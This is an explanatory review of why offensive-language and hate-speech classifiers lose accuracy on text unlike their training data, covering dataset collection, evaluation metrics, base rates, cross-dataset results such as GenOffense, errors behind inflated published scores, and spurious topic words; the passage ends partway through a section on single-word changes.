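# Why offensive language classifiers fail on new kinds of text

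## What offensive language classifiers do and how generalisation is tested

An offensive language classifier, or detector, is a program that labels text as offensive or not offensive, or scores how likely it is to be offensive. Social media companies use these programs because their users post far more than human moderators can read. Researchers have worked on the problem since the early 2010s. They usually train a classifier on part of a collection of posts and test it on the rest, which the better classifiers label much as people did. These classifiers do worse on posts from elsewhere, sometimes little better than guessing. They lack generalisation, the ability to maintain performance on text that differs from the training text in source, topic, time or purpose.

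### Offensive language, hate speech and toxicity

Offensive language is the broadest of the categories that researchers try to detect. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) defines it to include any profanity, as well as veiled or direct insults and threats. One of the paper's sample tweets, which contains the phrase "WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY FUCKING LIFE", counts as offensive under this definition even though it attacks nobody.

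Hate speech is a narrower category, defined as an attack on a person or group because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) quotes a tweet saying that anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has "no right to be alive in the US". The tweet contains no slurs or swear words, and the paper's classifier missed it.

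Toxic text is rude or disrespectful and likely to make people leave a discussion. Telling a fellow Wikipedia editor that he is too stupid to write an encyclopedia would be toxic but not hate speech, because the insult is not about a group he belongs to. The term "toxicity" is used by Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity and five related attributes, such as insult and threat. Jigsaw trained it mainly on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Researchers often use it as a ready-made classifier.

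### How a classifier is made

The work starts with collecting posts, but offensive ones are rare. Mandl, Modha and colleagues (2020) point out in *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* that a fully random sample contains very few hateful posts. Annotators would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones, so most teams search by keyword instead. Davidson and colleagues started with Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users had identified as hateful, and collected about 25,000 tweets containing them. By majority vote, annotators labelled only 5% as hate speech and another 76% as offensive but not hateful. Some harmless tweets were included because the list contained words like "bird" and "charlie".

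Zampieri and colleagues wanted roughly 30% of their tweets to be offensive and adjusted their search terms accordingly. In a trial run, only 5.9% of the tweets found with the phrase "they are" were offensive, so they dropped it. They added political terms such as "MAGA" and "liberals", the second of which returned 38% offensive tweets, and took half of the final dataset from political searches. A dataset's class balance, the share of its texts labelled offensive, therefore depends heavily on how the researchers searched and is a poor measure of how common offence is on the platform.

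People then label the posts, often two or three crowd workers to a post, and the majority decides. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had three workers label each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. All three chose different labels for 919 posts, which the team left out of its analysis. Mandl and colleagues told their annotators to leave out cases that even people would find hard to decide. Both choices are reasonable ways to get clean training data, but the test posts come from the same cleaned pool, so the test also lacks some of the hardest cases.

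Next comes training. The usual starting point since about 2019 has been BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning means training such a model a little further on the labelled posts. BERT converts each post into a list of numbers, *h*. An added layer multiplies *h* by a table of weights, *W*, and a function called softmax turns the result into probabilities for the two labels that sum to 1:

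probabilities = softmax(*Wh*)

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the annotators' labels as closely as possible. Dmonte, Arya and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalized Offensive Language Identification*, went through the training posts up to three times, set aside a fifth of them to check when further training stopped helping, and averaged the results of three runs. The model receives texts and labels but no definition of offence, so any pattern that predicts the labels will reduce its error, even if the pattern has nothing to do with offence.

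The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as offensive. A lower threshold catches more offensive texts but also flags more harmless ones. A threshold of 0.5 is common. For example, when Dmonte and colleagues tested Perspective, they counted a text as offensive if any of its six scores exceeded 0.5.

### Eight datasets and one pair of labels

Eight English datasets recur in this research. Dmonte and colleagues combined them into a benchmark called GenOffense and reported the shares below.

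| Dataset | Source of the posts | Original labels that became "offensive" | Offensive in training set | Offensive in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHSD | Twitter | hate speech; offensive language | 83% | 82% |
| HASOC | Twitter, Facebook | hateful, offensive or profane | 36% | 35% |
| HatEval | Twitter | hateful towards immigrants or women | 42% | 42% |
| HateXplain | Twitter, Gab | hateful; offensive | 59% | 58% |
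| OHS | Reddit | hateful | 21% | 20% |
| OLID | Twitter | offensive | 33% | 27% |
| TCC | Wikipedia talk pages | toxic, obscene, insult, threat and similar | 9% | 10% |
| TRAC | Facebook, Twitter, YouTube | overtly aggressive; covertly aggressive | 20% | 42% |

AHSD is the Hatebase collection by Davidson and colleagues, and OLID is the dataset by Zampieri and colleagues. HatEval comes from *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019), a competition on hate speech against immigrants and women. Half of HateXplain comes from Twitter and half from Gab, a social network that many people moved to after Twitter banned them. In HateXplain, 47% of the Gab posts are hateful, compared with 8% of the tweets. For OHS, Qian, Bethke and colleagues (*A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, 2019) picked ten Reddit forums with a reputation for toxicity, searched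 them for hate keywords and kept the whole conversation around each hit.

Two rows of the table need a caution. Dmonte and colleagues describe their HASOC data as the 2020 edition, but their 7,005 posts match the 2019 edition. *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the 2019 edition at exactly that size, with 36% of posts offensive, whereas about half of the English part of the 2020 edition is offensive. Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues (2020) describe the TRAC corpus as YouTube comments in the abstract of *Developing a Multilingual Annotated Corpus of Misogyny and Aggression*, but they also list Facebook and Twitter as sources. They looked for material where misogyny seemed likely, such as women's fashion videos and news about violent crime involving women.

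None of these datasets is recent, but researchers still use them. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) uses OLID, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) uses HateXplain.

To compare datasets with such different labels, Dmonte and colleagues reduced every scheme to the top level of OLID's, which has two values, offensive and not offensive. For AHSD and HateXplain, they merged the hateful and the merely offensive posts. For TRAC they merged open and covert aggression, and for TCC all the varieties of toxic comment. Posts in HatEval and OHS were labelled only as hateful or not hateful, so "hateful" became "offensive" and everything else became "not offensive". As a result, the same label can mean different things in different datasets. OHS annotators used Facebook's definition of hate speech, a direct attack on people based on protected characteristics. A Reddit comment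 full of swearing that attacks no group therefore counts as not offensive in OHS, though the same words in a tweet would count as offensive in OLID.

### Three kinds of test

The standard test in the field is the held-out test, in which researchers set aside part of a dataset before training and score the classifier on that part. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) explain in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that this test assumes the training posts, the test posts and the posts the classifier will meet in future all come from the same distribution. If the dataset was collected by keyword search, the search shaped both the training and test posts, so a classifier that has learned only the patterns produced by the search can still score well.

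In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a classifier on one labelled dataset and test it on another. Dmonte and colleagues trained a BERT model on each of their eight training sets and tested each model on all eight test sets, which gave eight scores on held-out text from the same dataset and 56 cross-dataset scores. They also trained on seven datasets together and tested on the eighth. Scores nearly always fall in such tests; Yin and Zubiaga cite experiments with BERT on four datasets in which the drop ranged from 2 to 30 points. A domain shift is any difference between the text a classifier was trained on and the text it later classifies. A cross-dataset test usually involves several, since the second dataset may differ in platform, topic, date, labelling rules and class balance.

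The remaining test uses a random sample of posts from the platform where the classifier will be used. People label the posts, and researchers compare those labels with the classifier's output. This test comes closest to measuring how well the classifier would work in practice, but it is expensive. If 1% of posts are offensive, annotators must label about 50,000 to find 500 offensive ones. At least seven of the eight datasets above came from keyword searches or hand-picked sources, so even a good cross-dataset score mostly shows that a classifier trained on one filtered collection works on another.

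### The measures

Setting a classifier's labels beside the annotators' gives four counts. True positives (TP) are offensive texts that the classifier flags, and false positives (FP) are harmless texts that it flags. False negatives (FN) are offensive texts that it lets through, and true negatives are harmless texts that it lets through. The common measures follow from these:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

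recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro-F1 = (F1 for "offensive" + F1 for "not offensive") / 2

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive texts that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores calculated by treating each class in turn as the one to be found, so a small class counts as much as a large one.

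That last step matters in OLID's test set, where 620 of 860 tweets are not offensive. A program that labelled every tweet "not offensive" would be right 72% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.84 for the "not offensive" class and zero for the offensive one, for a macro-F1 of 0.42. The best model that Zampieri and colleagues trained, a convolutional neural network, scored 0.90 and 0.70 on the two classes, for a macro-F1 of 0.80. With two classes, always choosing the more common label gives a macro-F1 between 0.33 and 0.50, depending on the class balance, so a classifier that scores in the 0.40s has learned little that helps on that test. Averages that weight classes by size can hide poor results on a small class. Davidson and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.90 for a classifier whose precision on hate speech was 0.44 and whose recall was 0.61.

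Unlike these measures, average precision does not depend on the choice of threshold. The researcher ranks the texts from the highest classifier score to the lowest, moves the threshold down the list, and plots precision against recall at each point. Average precision is the area under that curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of offensive texts in the sample. An average precision of 0.30 is therefore worse than chance when half the texts are offensive, but thirty times chance when 1% are.

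Kappa measures agreement between raters, usually the human annotators, beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two annotators each call 10% of posts offensive and agree on 90% of all posts. Chance alone would have them agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.44. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and Fleiss's is for several. Zampieri and colleagues obtained a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83 among five annotators, which is high, but they computed it on 21 tweets. Mathew and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure, of 0.46 for HateXplain and note that this is much higher than in other hate speech datasets.

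### What the base rate does to precision

The base rate is the share of offensive or hateful text in the stream where a classifier is used. It matters because precision depends on it even if the classifier stays exactly the same. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags. Then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

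If half of 10,000 texts are offensive, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 4,500 of the 5,000 offensive texts and 250 of the 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 95%. If only 1% of the 10,000 texts are offensive, the same classifier flags 90 of the 100 offensive texts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision is then about 15%, so roughly six of every seven texts it flags are harmless.

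Macro-F1 also falls, from 0.92 to 0.62, even though the classifier treats offensive and harmless texts the same way as before. Getting back to 95% precision at the lower base rate, with recall unchanged, would require cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.05%. A fall in score between two datasets can therefore come from a difference in class balance as well as from something the classifier failed to learn.

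### Why classifiers might fail on new text

Researchers offer three explanations for these failures. The first is that classifiers learn to rely on words and topics that go with the offensive label in the training data but are less reliable signals in other text. The second is that datasets and annotators differ on what counts as offensive, so a classifier that closely matches one standard will make errors under another. The third is that test sets differ from real traffic, mainly because they contain far more offensive text, so a high score on them was never good evidence of how a classifier would perform in use.

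## How far scores fall from one dataset to another

Around 2018, more researchers began training offensive language classifiers on one dataset and testing them on another, and scores fell in nearly every comparison. The size of the drop is harder to determine, since it depends on the model and the pair of datasets. Some early drops also look larger than they were because errors had inflated the starting scores.

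### The first studies

Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, trained a linear support vector machine on each of nine English datasets from Twitter, Wikipedia and news sites. This simple classifier gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. They chose it over stronger models because they could see what it had learned. They measured F1 for the abusive class alone, and it often fell by more than half when they tested a classifier on a dataset it had not been trained on.

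More training data did not make up for training on text from a different source. A classifier trained on about 1,200 Fox News comments scored 0.49 on other comments from the same dataset. One trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments scored 0.13 on the same test. Scores fell except when a classifier trained on one of the four Wikipedia datasets was tested on another. Karan and Šnajder drew no conclusions from those results because the four datasets share many of their texts (two are almost identical).

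In the same year, Gröndahl and colleagues took neural networks trained on one dataset and tested them on another, using four datasets in all. Yin and Zubiaga report that two kinds of network each lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 (a point is 0.01) on unfamiliar Twitter data. They add that the team did not use the same type of model in all its tests, so the figure is rough. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the choice of model matters less than the data and the labelling rules. They also failed to reproduce one of the best results in the field, an F1 of 0.93 that Badjatiya and colleagues had published in 2017.

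### Mistakes behind the best published scores

A classifier's score can fall sharply on a new dataset because the classifier does badly on the new data or because its original score was too high. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) found both causes when they examined the classifier by Badjatiya and colleagues and another by Agrawal and Awekar, who had reported an F1 of 0.94. Both teams had trained and tested on data from about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled racist, sexist or neither. Arango and colleagues reproduced the published scores with the published code, then found a mistake in each team's procedure.

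Badjatiya and colleagues built a two-stage classifier. A neural network first learned from the labelled tweets to represent each word as a list of numbers. A decision-tree model then labelled each tweet using the average of its words' lists. The team excluded its test tweets from training in the second stage but not the first, so the word representations already carried information about the test labels. When Arango and colleagues trained both stages on the training tweets alone, macro-F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.731.

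Agrawal and Awekar had too few hateful tweets, so they used three copies of each. This technique, called oversampling, is sound if the test set is put aside first, but they copied the tweets before splitting the data, which left copies of the same tweet in both the training and test sets. If 15% of the tweets go to the test set, each of a hateful test tweet's two other copies has an 85% chance of being in the training set, so about 98% of the hateful test tweets (1 − 0.15²) also occur in training. A program that only memorised tweets could score almost perfectly. (Arango and colleagues put the overlap at 38%, but that is the share of all hateful tweets with copies in both sets. Nearly all the others have all three copies in the training set and so don't appear in the test.) When the copying was done after the split, macro-F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.796.

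The corrected classifiers then labelled the HatEval tweets about immigrants and women. They scored 0.475 and 0.472, and each found only about 13% of the hateful tweets. Labelling every tweet "not hateful" would have scored 0.37. The first classifier's HatEval score was 46 points below its published score, with 20 points due to the mistake and 26 to the change of dataset. For the second classifier, the mistake accounted for 15 points and the change of dataset for 32. These splits are approximate because the corrected scores average three classes and the HatEval scores average two.

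Even the corrected scores overstated how well the classifiers worked, because two people had written 65% of the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection. A classifier could do well by recognising how those two wrote. Arango and colleagues therefore split the tweets again so that no user's tweets appeared in both the training and test sets. Macro-F1 fell to 0.44 for one classifier and 0.35 for the other, though both had once scored above 0.90 on the same dataset.

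They also tried to fix the training set by capping each user at 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from AHSD, the Hatebase collection. The new set was half the size of the original. Trained on it, the two classifiers reached 0.52 and 0.54 on HatEval. The classifiers found far more of the hateful tweets than before, but also raised many more false alarms. The dependence on a few users was real, but removing much of it recovered only 4 to 7 points.

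### BERT on four Twitter datasets

BERT improved scores, and in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) tested whether the gains carried over from one dataset to another. They used Waseem and Hovy's dataset, AHSD, OLID and Founta and colleagues' collection of about 100,000 tweets. All four come from Twitter, so differences between platforms cannot explain a drop in scores.

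The drop of 2 to 30 points that Yin and Zubiaga cite comes from these tests, but the published scores show a wider range. Across the test sets, models trained on other datasets scored 2 to 41 points lower than the model trained on matching data. The largest gap is on AHSD, where the matching model scored 0.94 and the one trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 0.53. Most of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset had disappeared from Twitter by then, and Swamy and colleagues could retrieve only 17 of the original 1,972, so the model trained on it had learned almost entirely from examples of sexism.

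The smallest gaps were on the Founta test set, where the models trained on OLID and AHSD came within 2 points of the model trained on Founta. The OLID model scored 0.92 there but only 0.77 on OLID itself. Some test sets are easier than others, so a classifier can score higher on a new dataset than on its own. Comparing models with different training data on the same test set is therefore safer than comparing one model's scores across test sets. Swamy and colleagues attribute the good match between OLID and Founta to shared vocabulary. A search of the Founta tweets for OLID's search terms returned about 6,600 hits.

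### Eight datasets tested against one another

These studies used different models on mostly different datasets, and Yin and Zubiaga warn against ranking models across them. Dmonte and colleagues avoided this problem in the GenOffense benchmark by running the same four models on all eight datasets. One was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word. The others were BERT and two versions of it, HateBERT and fBERT, that other researchers had trained further on abusive or offensive text.

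Each model was trained on one dataset at a time (one-to-one), on seven datasets with the eighth as the test (All-1), and on all eight together, a total of 83,749 posts (All). BERT's macro-F1 scores were as follows, with averages calculated from the published scores.

| Training data | AHSD | HASOC | HatEval | HateXplain | OHS | OLID | TCC | TRAC | Average on the other seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
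| AHSD | **0.93** | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| HASOC | 0.62 | **0.76** | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| HatEval | 0.61 | 0.44 | **0.59** | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| HateXplain | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 | **0.78** | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| OHS | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.39 | **0.77** | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| OLID | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.57 | **0.81** | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
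| TCC | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 | **0.88** | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| TRAC | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | **0.86** | 0.64 |
| All | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.78 | – |
| All-1 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.65 | – |

The bold scores, for models tested on held-out posts from their own dataset, average 0.80, while the 56 cross-dataset scores average 0.59. Differences in test difficulty cannot explain this 21-point gap, because every test set counts equally in both averages. Excluding the model trained on OHS raises the cross-dataset average only to 0.62, so the gap does not come from one bad dataset either. The model trained on the matching dataset did better in 55 of the 56 comparisons. The exception was on HatEval, where the matching model scored 0.59 and the model trained on HateXplain scored 0.63.

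Individual scores vary widely around that average. A model trained on OLID scored 0.85 on TCC's Wikipedia comments, which would be a respectable result for a model trained on those comments. Nine of the 56 scores are below 0.50, the highest score a program could get on a two-class test by always choosing the more common label. Six of those nine came from the OHS model.

The other three models show the same pattern:

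| Model | Own test set | Other seven | All | All-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| HateBERT | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| fBERT | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

BERT scored 8 points higher than the LSTM on both familiar and unfamiliar data, so both models lost 21 points moving from one to the other. fBERT lost the least, about 15 points, and did slightly better than BERT on unfamiliar datasets. It also beat BERT on average in the one-to-one tests, 0.63 to 0.62, even when the average includes each model's own test set. HateBERT did not beat BERT on average, but Dmonte and colleagues report that neither specialised model did.

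### Training on several datasets together

BERT averaged 0.79 in the All condition, where it was trained on all the datasets together. Dmonte and colleagues write that this approach gave the best performance on every dataset, but for BERT it did so only on HatEval, where the score rose from 0.59 to 0.74. On the other seven tests, the model trained on the matching dataset alone did as well or better, and on TRAC it scored 8 points higher. The All model had also seen training posts from every dataset it was tested on, so its 0.79 is a score on familiar data.

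All-1 is the condition closest to real use, where a classifier is used on posts from a source absent from its training data. BERT's average score there was 0.59, no better than the average for models trained on a single dataset, even though the pooled training sets held between 64,000 and 79,000 posts and the largest single one held fewer than 20,000. On each of the eight tests, at least one single dataset produced a better model than the other seven combined, but someone building a classifier for a new platform could not have known in advance which one.

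Dmonte and colleagues conclude that many models trained on a single dataset beat those trained on seven pooled datasets (All-1), but their comparison favors the single-dataset models. The single-dataset averages include each model's score on its own test set, while the All-1 average by design includes no such score. On test sets from other datasets alone, the models trained on OLID, TCC, TRAC and AHSD still score higher than All-1, the HateXplain model scores about the same, and the remaining three score lower.

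Much of the poor All-1 average comes from AHSD, where BERT scored 0.38. Over the other seven tests, All-1 averages 0.62 and models trained on single datasets average 0.59, so pooling helps slightly. Dmonte and colleagues write that the BERT-type models beat the LSTM on every combination of datasets, yet the LSTM has the higher All-1 average because it scored 0.87 on AHSD after training on the other seven datasets. On the remaining tests, BERT averages 0.62 and the LSTM 0.56.

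There are other strange results. For example, an LSTM trained on OHS scored 0.81 on TRAC, 13 points more than the LSTM trained on TRAC itself. The paper does not report how much the three runs behind each score differed, so the averages over many pairs of datasets are more trustworthy than the score for any single pair.

Dmonte and colleagues also trained BERT on random samples of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and more posts from each dataset. Its average score across the eight tests did not improve as the samples grew.

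### Which datasets transfer best

BERT models trained on OLID score highest on other datasets, with an average of 0.66, followed by those trained on TCC and TRAC (both 0.64) and AHSD (0.63). Dmonte and colleagues credit the breadth of the training data, because OLID and TCC cover many types of offensive content and AHSD has both hate speech and general offensive language. Models trained on HatEval and OHS, which are labelled only for hate speech, score lowest.

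Breadth explains only part of the ranking. HASOC covers hateful, offensive and profane posts, but with BERT it transfers no better than HatEval. TRAC is the smallest of the eight datasets, and much of its material was chosen because it was likely to be misogynistic, yet it does as well as TCC. The order also depends on the model. HASOC comes first with fBERT, at 0.68. With all four models, OLID and TCC are among the top three and OHS is last.

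A second comparison supports this. Dmonte and colleagues merged the eight test sets and tested each of the eight BERT models on the result. The OLID model did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.75, followed by the models trained on AHSD (0.73) and TCC (0.71). The AHSD model had an advantage because AHSD posts make up 27% of the merged test set, while OLID posts make up only 5%.

Earlier researchers gave other reasons for good transfer. Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of abusive posts transfer better. But in GenOffense, TCC and AHSD transfer about equally well, although 9% of TCC's training posts are offensive, compared with 83% of AHSD's. Wiegand and colleagues found in 2019 that the Wikipedia comments behind TCC were among the best training data. According to Yin and Zubiaga, Wiegand's group attributed this to plenty of explicit abuse and a less biased way of collecting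 posts. That would also fit TCC's results in GenOffense, but nobody has varied one of these properties while holding the others constant, and eight datasets are too few to separate their effects by comparing existing results.

The same difficulty undermines Dmonte and colleagues' explanation of the OHS results. The BERT model trained on OHS averages 0.40 on the other tests. They attribute this to the platform, because OHS is the only Reddit dataset in the benchmark, and they rule out size because it is not the smallest. But OHS also differs from most of the other datasets in other ways. Its annotators marked only hate speech, its posts come from whole conversations, and only about a fifth of them are offensive. That last difference matters for the model's lowest score, 0.20 on AHSD, where four posts in five are offensive. With only one Reddit dataset, the benchmark cannot separate the effect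 of the platform from the effects of these other differences.

Two other results in the table count against the Reddit explanation. TCC is the only Wikipedia dataset, yet it transfers well. Models trained on other datasets average 0.57 on the OHS test, the same as on HASOC and slightly better than on HatEval or HateXplain, but they should have had unusual trouble with it if Reddit's language were the obstacle. The failure occurs only when models are trained on OHS and tested on the other datasets. A second Reddit dataset, labelled for offensive language in general, would settle the question better than any further analysis of OHS.

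### Public systems without further training

Many organisations use an existing classifier instead of training their own. Dmonte and colleagues tested Perspective, ToxicBERT (a public model), and four language models that are now outdated (OpenAI's Davinci-003, Falcon-7B, T0 and MPT-7B). They gave the language models a short definition of offensive language that covered profanity, insults and threats, and asked them whether each comment was offensive.

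Perspective had the highest average macro-F1 (0.71), followed by ToxicBERT (0.69), Davinci-003 and Falcon-7B (both 0.65), T0 (0.56) and MPT-7B (0.43). In the scores Dmonte and colleagues report, Perspective was best on three of the eight datasets (AHSD, HateXplain and OHS), although they write that it was best on six. ToxicBERT led on HASOC, OLID and TCC, Falcon-7B led on HatEval, and MPT-7B led narrowly on TRAC.

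Perspective's average also needs adjusting because its developers trained it mainly on TCC. ToxicBERT's developers did the same, so the two models' TCC scores of 0.92 and 0.96 reflect performance on familiar data. Without TCC, Perspective averages 0.67 and ToxicBERT 0.65, level with Falcon-7B. The BERT model that Dmonte and colleagues fine-tuned on 12,000 TCC comments averages 0.64 on the same seven tests. Perspective, which companies and researchers use as a ready-made standard, was therefore about 3 points better on unfamiliar datasets than a model that a small team could train in an afternoon.

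All six systems did badly on OHS, where the best score was 0.56, and five did badly on HatEval. Dmonte and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise across tasks and platforms. But the low scores are at least partly due to a mismatch in labels, since the systems were detecting offensive language and the annotators of those two datasets had marked only hate speech.

They also tested BERT, HateBERT and fBERT without fine-tuning, classifying each post by whether its numerical representation was closer to that of the label "positive" or "negative". HateBERT averaged 0.49 and the other two 0.36, about what a program would get by giving every post the same label. BERT's ability in the one-to-one tests therefore came from training on the labelled posts.

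### The gap in 2026

Papers newer than GenOffense still report this drop. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026), which aims to improve transfer, a BERT model scores 0.78 on its own dataset and 0.61 and 0.59 on two others. Another, trained on a different dataset, falls from 0.84 to 0.62 on both of the datasets it wasn't trained on. These losses of 17 to 22 points are close to the GenOffense average. The scores come from four runs with different random starting points, which varied by about 2 points at most, so chance in training cannot explain the losses. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) likewise find that fine-tuning usually gives the best results on a model's own dataset but unstable results on others.

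Ready-made detectors are still just as uneven. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on four hate speech benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an F1 of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.56 on another. A RoBERTa model scored 0.69 on that second benchmark and 0.91 on AHSD. Without a classifier trained on each benchmark for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the difference arises because some benchmarks are harder.

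In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026), a detector called Bielik-Guard scores 0.88 on a general Polish dataset and 0.63 on posts labelled for misogyny. These posts are harder, but HerBERT, a Polish relative of BERT, labels 76% of the misogyny test posts correctly after training on others from the same collection. It does much worse after training only on the general dataset.

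## The view that classifiers learn words and topics instead of offence

The most common explanation for these losses is that classifiers learn which words and topics go with the offensive label instead of what makes a text offensive. Some of those words are insults, which offend nearly everywhere. Others are shortcuts, which predict the label in one dataset because of how its makers collected it or how people write on one site, but cause errors on text from elsewhere.

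### How "football" came to predict abuse

Waseem and Hovy's dataset is the clearest example. They searched Twitter for 17 terms they expected to find in hateful tweets. The search returned many arguments about women in sport, particularly about whether women should be football commentators, and many of those tweets were sexist. It returned very little ordinary football talk, so "football" appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets in the finished dataset, even though the annotators had done nothing wrong. A classifier that gave the word a high weight would score well on the held-out test but misclassify ordinary tweets about football.

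Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found the problem by ranking words by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the abusive label:

PMI = log [ P(abusive | word) / P(abusive) ]

A word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with abuse is zero if tweets containing it are abusive as often as tweets in general, and rises as the word becomes a better sign of abuse. In Founta and colleagues' dataset, which is close to a random sample of Twitter, the ten words with the highest PMI are nearly all swear words, slurs and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Two other datasets built around chosen topics had similar problems. In one, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, and "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words. In the other, common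 Arabic names such as Nahid were associated with abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets, chosen at random from those mentioning football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, or 350 tweets, as abusive. The team read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of the flagged tweets were not.

Wiegand and colleagues also deleted 25 topic words from the dataset and retrained the classifier. F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.747, a large drop for so few words, but the classifier kept most of its performance. It may have learned something about abuse as well, or found other shortcuts. They had looked for topic words only among the 100 most predictive words, so others may have remained, and the classifier could still learn the writing habits of the dataset's few prolific authors.

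Some researchers blame topic-based collection for much of the poor transfer between datasets. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments and on Founta's tweets, both close to random samples, scored about 0.85 on each other's data, while classifiers trained on the three topic-based datasets scored between 0.53 and 0.62 on one another's. But the topic-based datasets also came from different sites, and their abuse was less explicit, which makes it harder to detect in any dataset.

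Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed one of these differences by drawing both kinds of sample from the same source. They took 20,000 Wikipedia comments at random and another 20,000 containing topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". A classifier trained and tested within the random sample had an F1 of 0.66 on abusive comments. Within the topic sample the score was 0.52, although part of that drop may have come from the topic sample containing fewer abusive comments. On a second source, Civil Comments, the scores were 0.34 and 0.29. Topic-based collection made abuse harder to detect, but the change of source had a larger effect.

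### Chess comments flagged as hate speech

In the best-known story about misleading words, YouTube blocked the channel of chess presenter Antonio Radić in June 2020, during a podcast about the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, and restored it within 24 hours. Radić suspected that talk of "black against white" had caused the block. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, YouTube said only that removing the video was a mistake, so nobody outside the company knows whether a classifier was responsible.

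Rupak Sarkar and Ashique KhudaBukhsh of Carnegie Mellon University tested whether talk of black and white pieces, attacks and defences in chess could confuse a hate speech classifier. They trained one BERT model on tweets and another on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, then ran both on 681,995 comments on 8,818 videos from five popular chess channels. The Twitter-trained model flagged 1.25% of the comments, or about 8,500, and the Stormfront-trained model flagged 0.43%, or about 2,900. People checked a sample of 1,000 flagged comments and found that 82.4% were harmless. For the Twitter-trained model alone the share was about 87%, which means that it wrongly flagged about 7,400 comments.

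The 7,400 false alarms are about 1.1% of all the comments, so the Twitter-trained model did not flag roughly 99% of the harmless ones. These figures don't show that such classifiers often mistake chess talk for hate speech.

Precision was low because hate speech is very rare in chess comments. If one comment in 1,000 were hateful, a classifier that found every hateful comment and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the rest would have a precision of only 8%. We should therefore expect a high share of flagged comments to be harmless even with a good classifier, whether or not chess vocabulary confuses it.

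The study also did not test the suspected words by altering them. Replacing "black" and "white" with "red" and "blue" in the flagged comments and running the classifiers again would have shown whether those words mattered. The same models could also be run on comments about cooking or gardening. If they flagged 1% of those too, chess vocabulary would not be the reason. The experiment also differed from the incident, since it used comments from viewers, whereas YouTube had blocked a presenter.

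### What happens when one word changes

Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report that toxicity classifiers label "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as not toxic. The sentences differ in only one word, so that word must cause the different labels.

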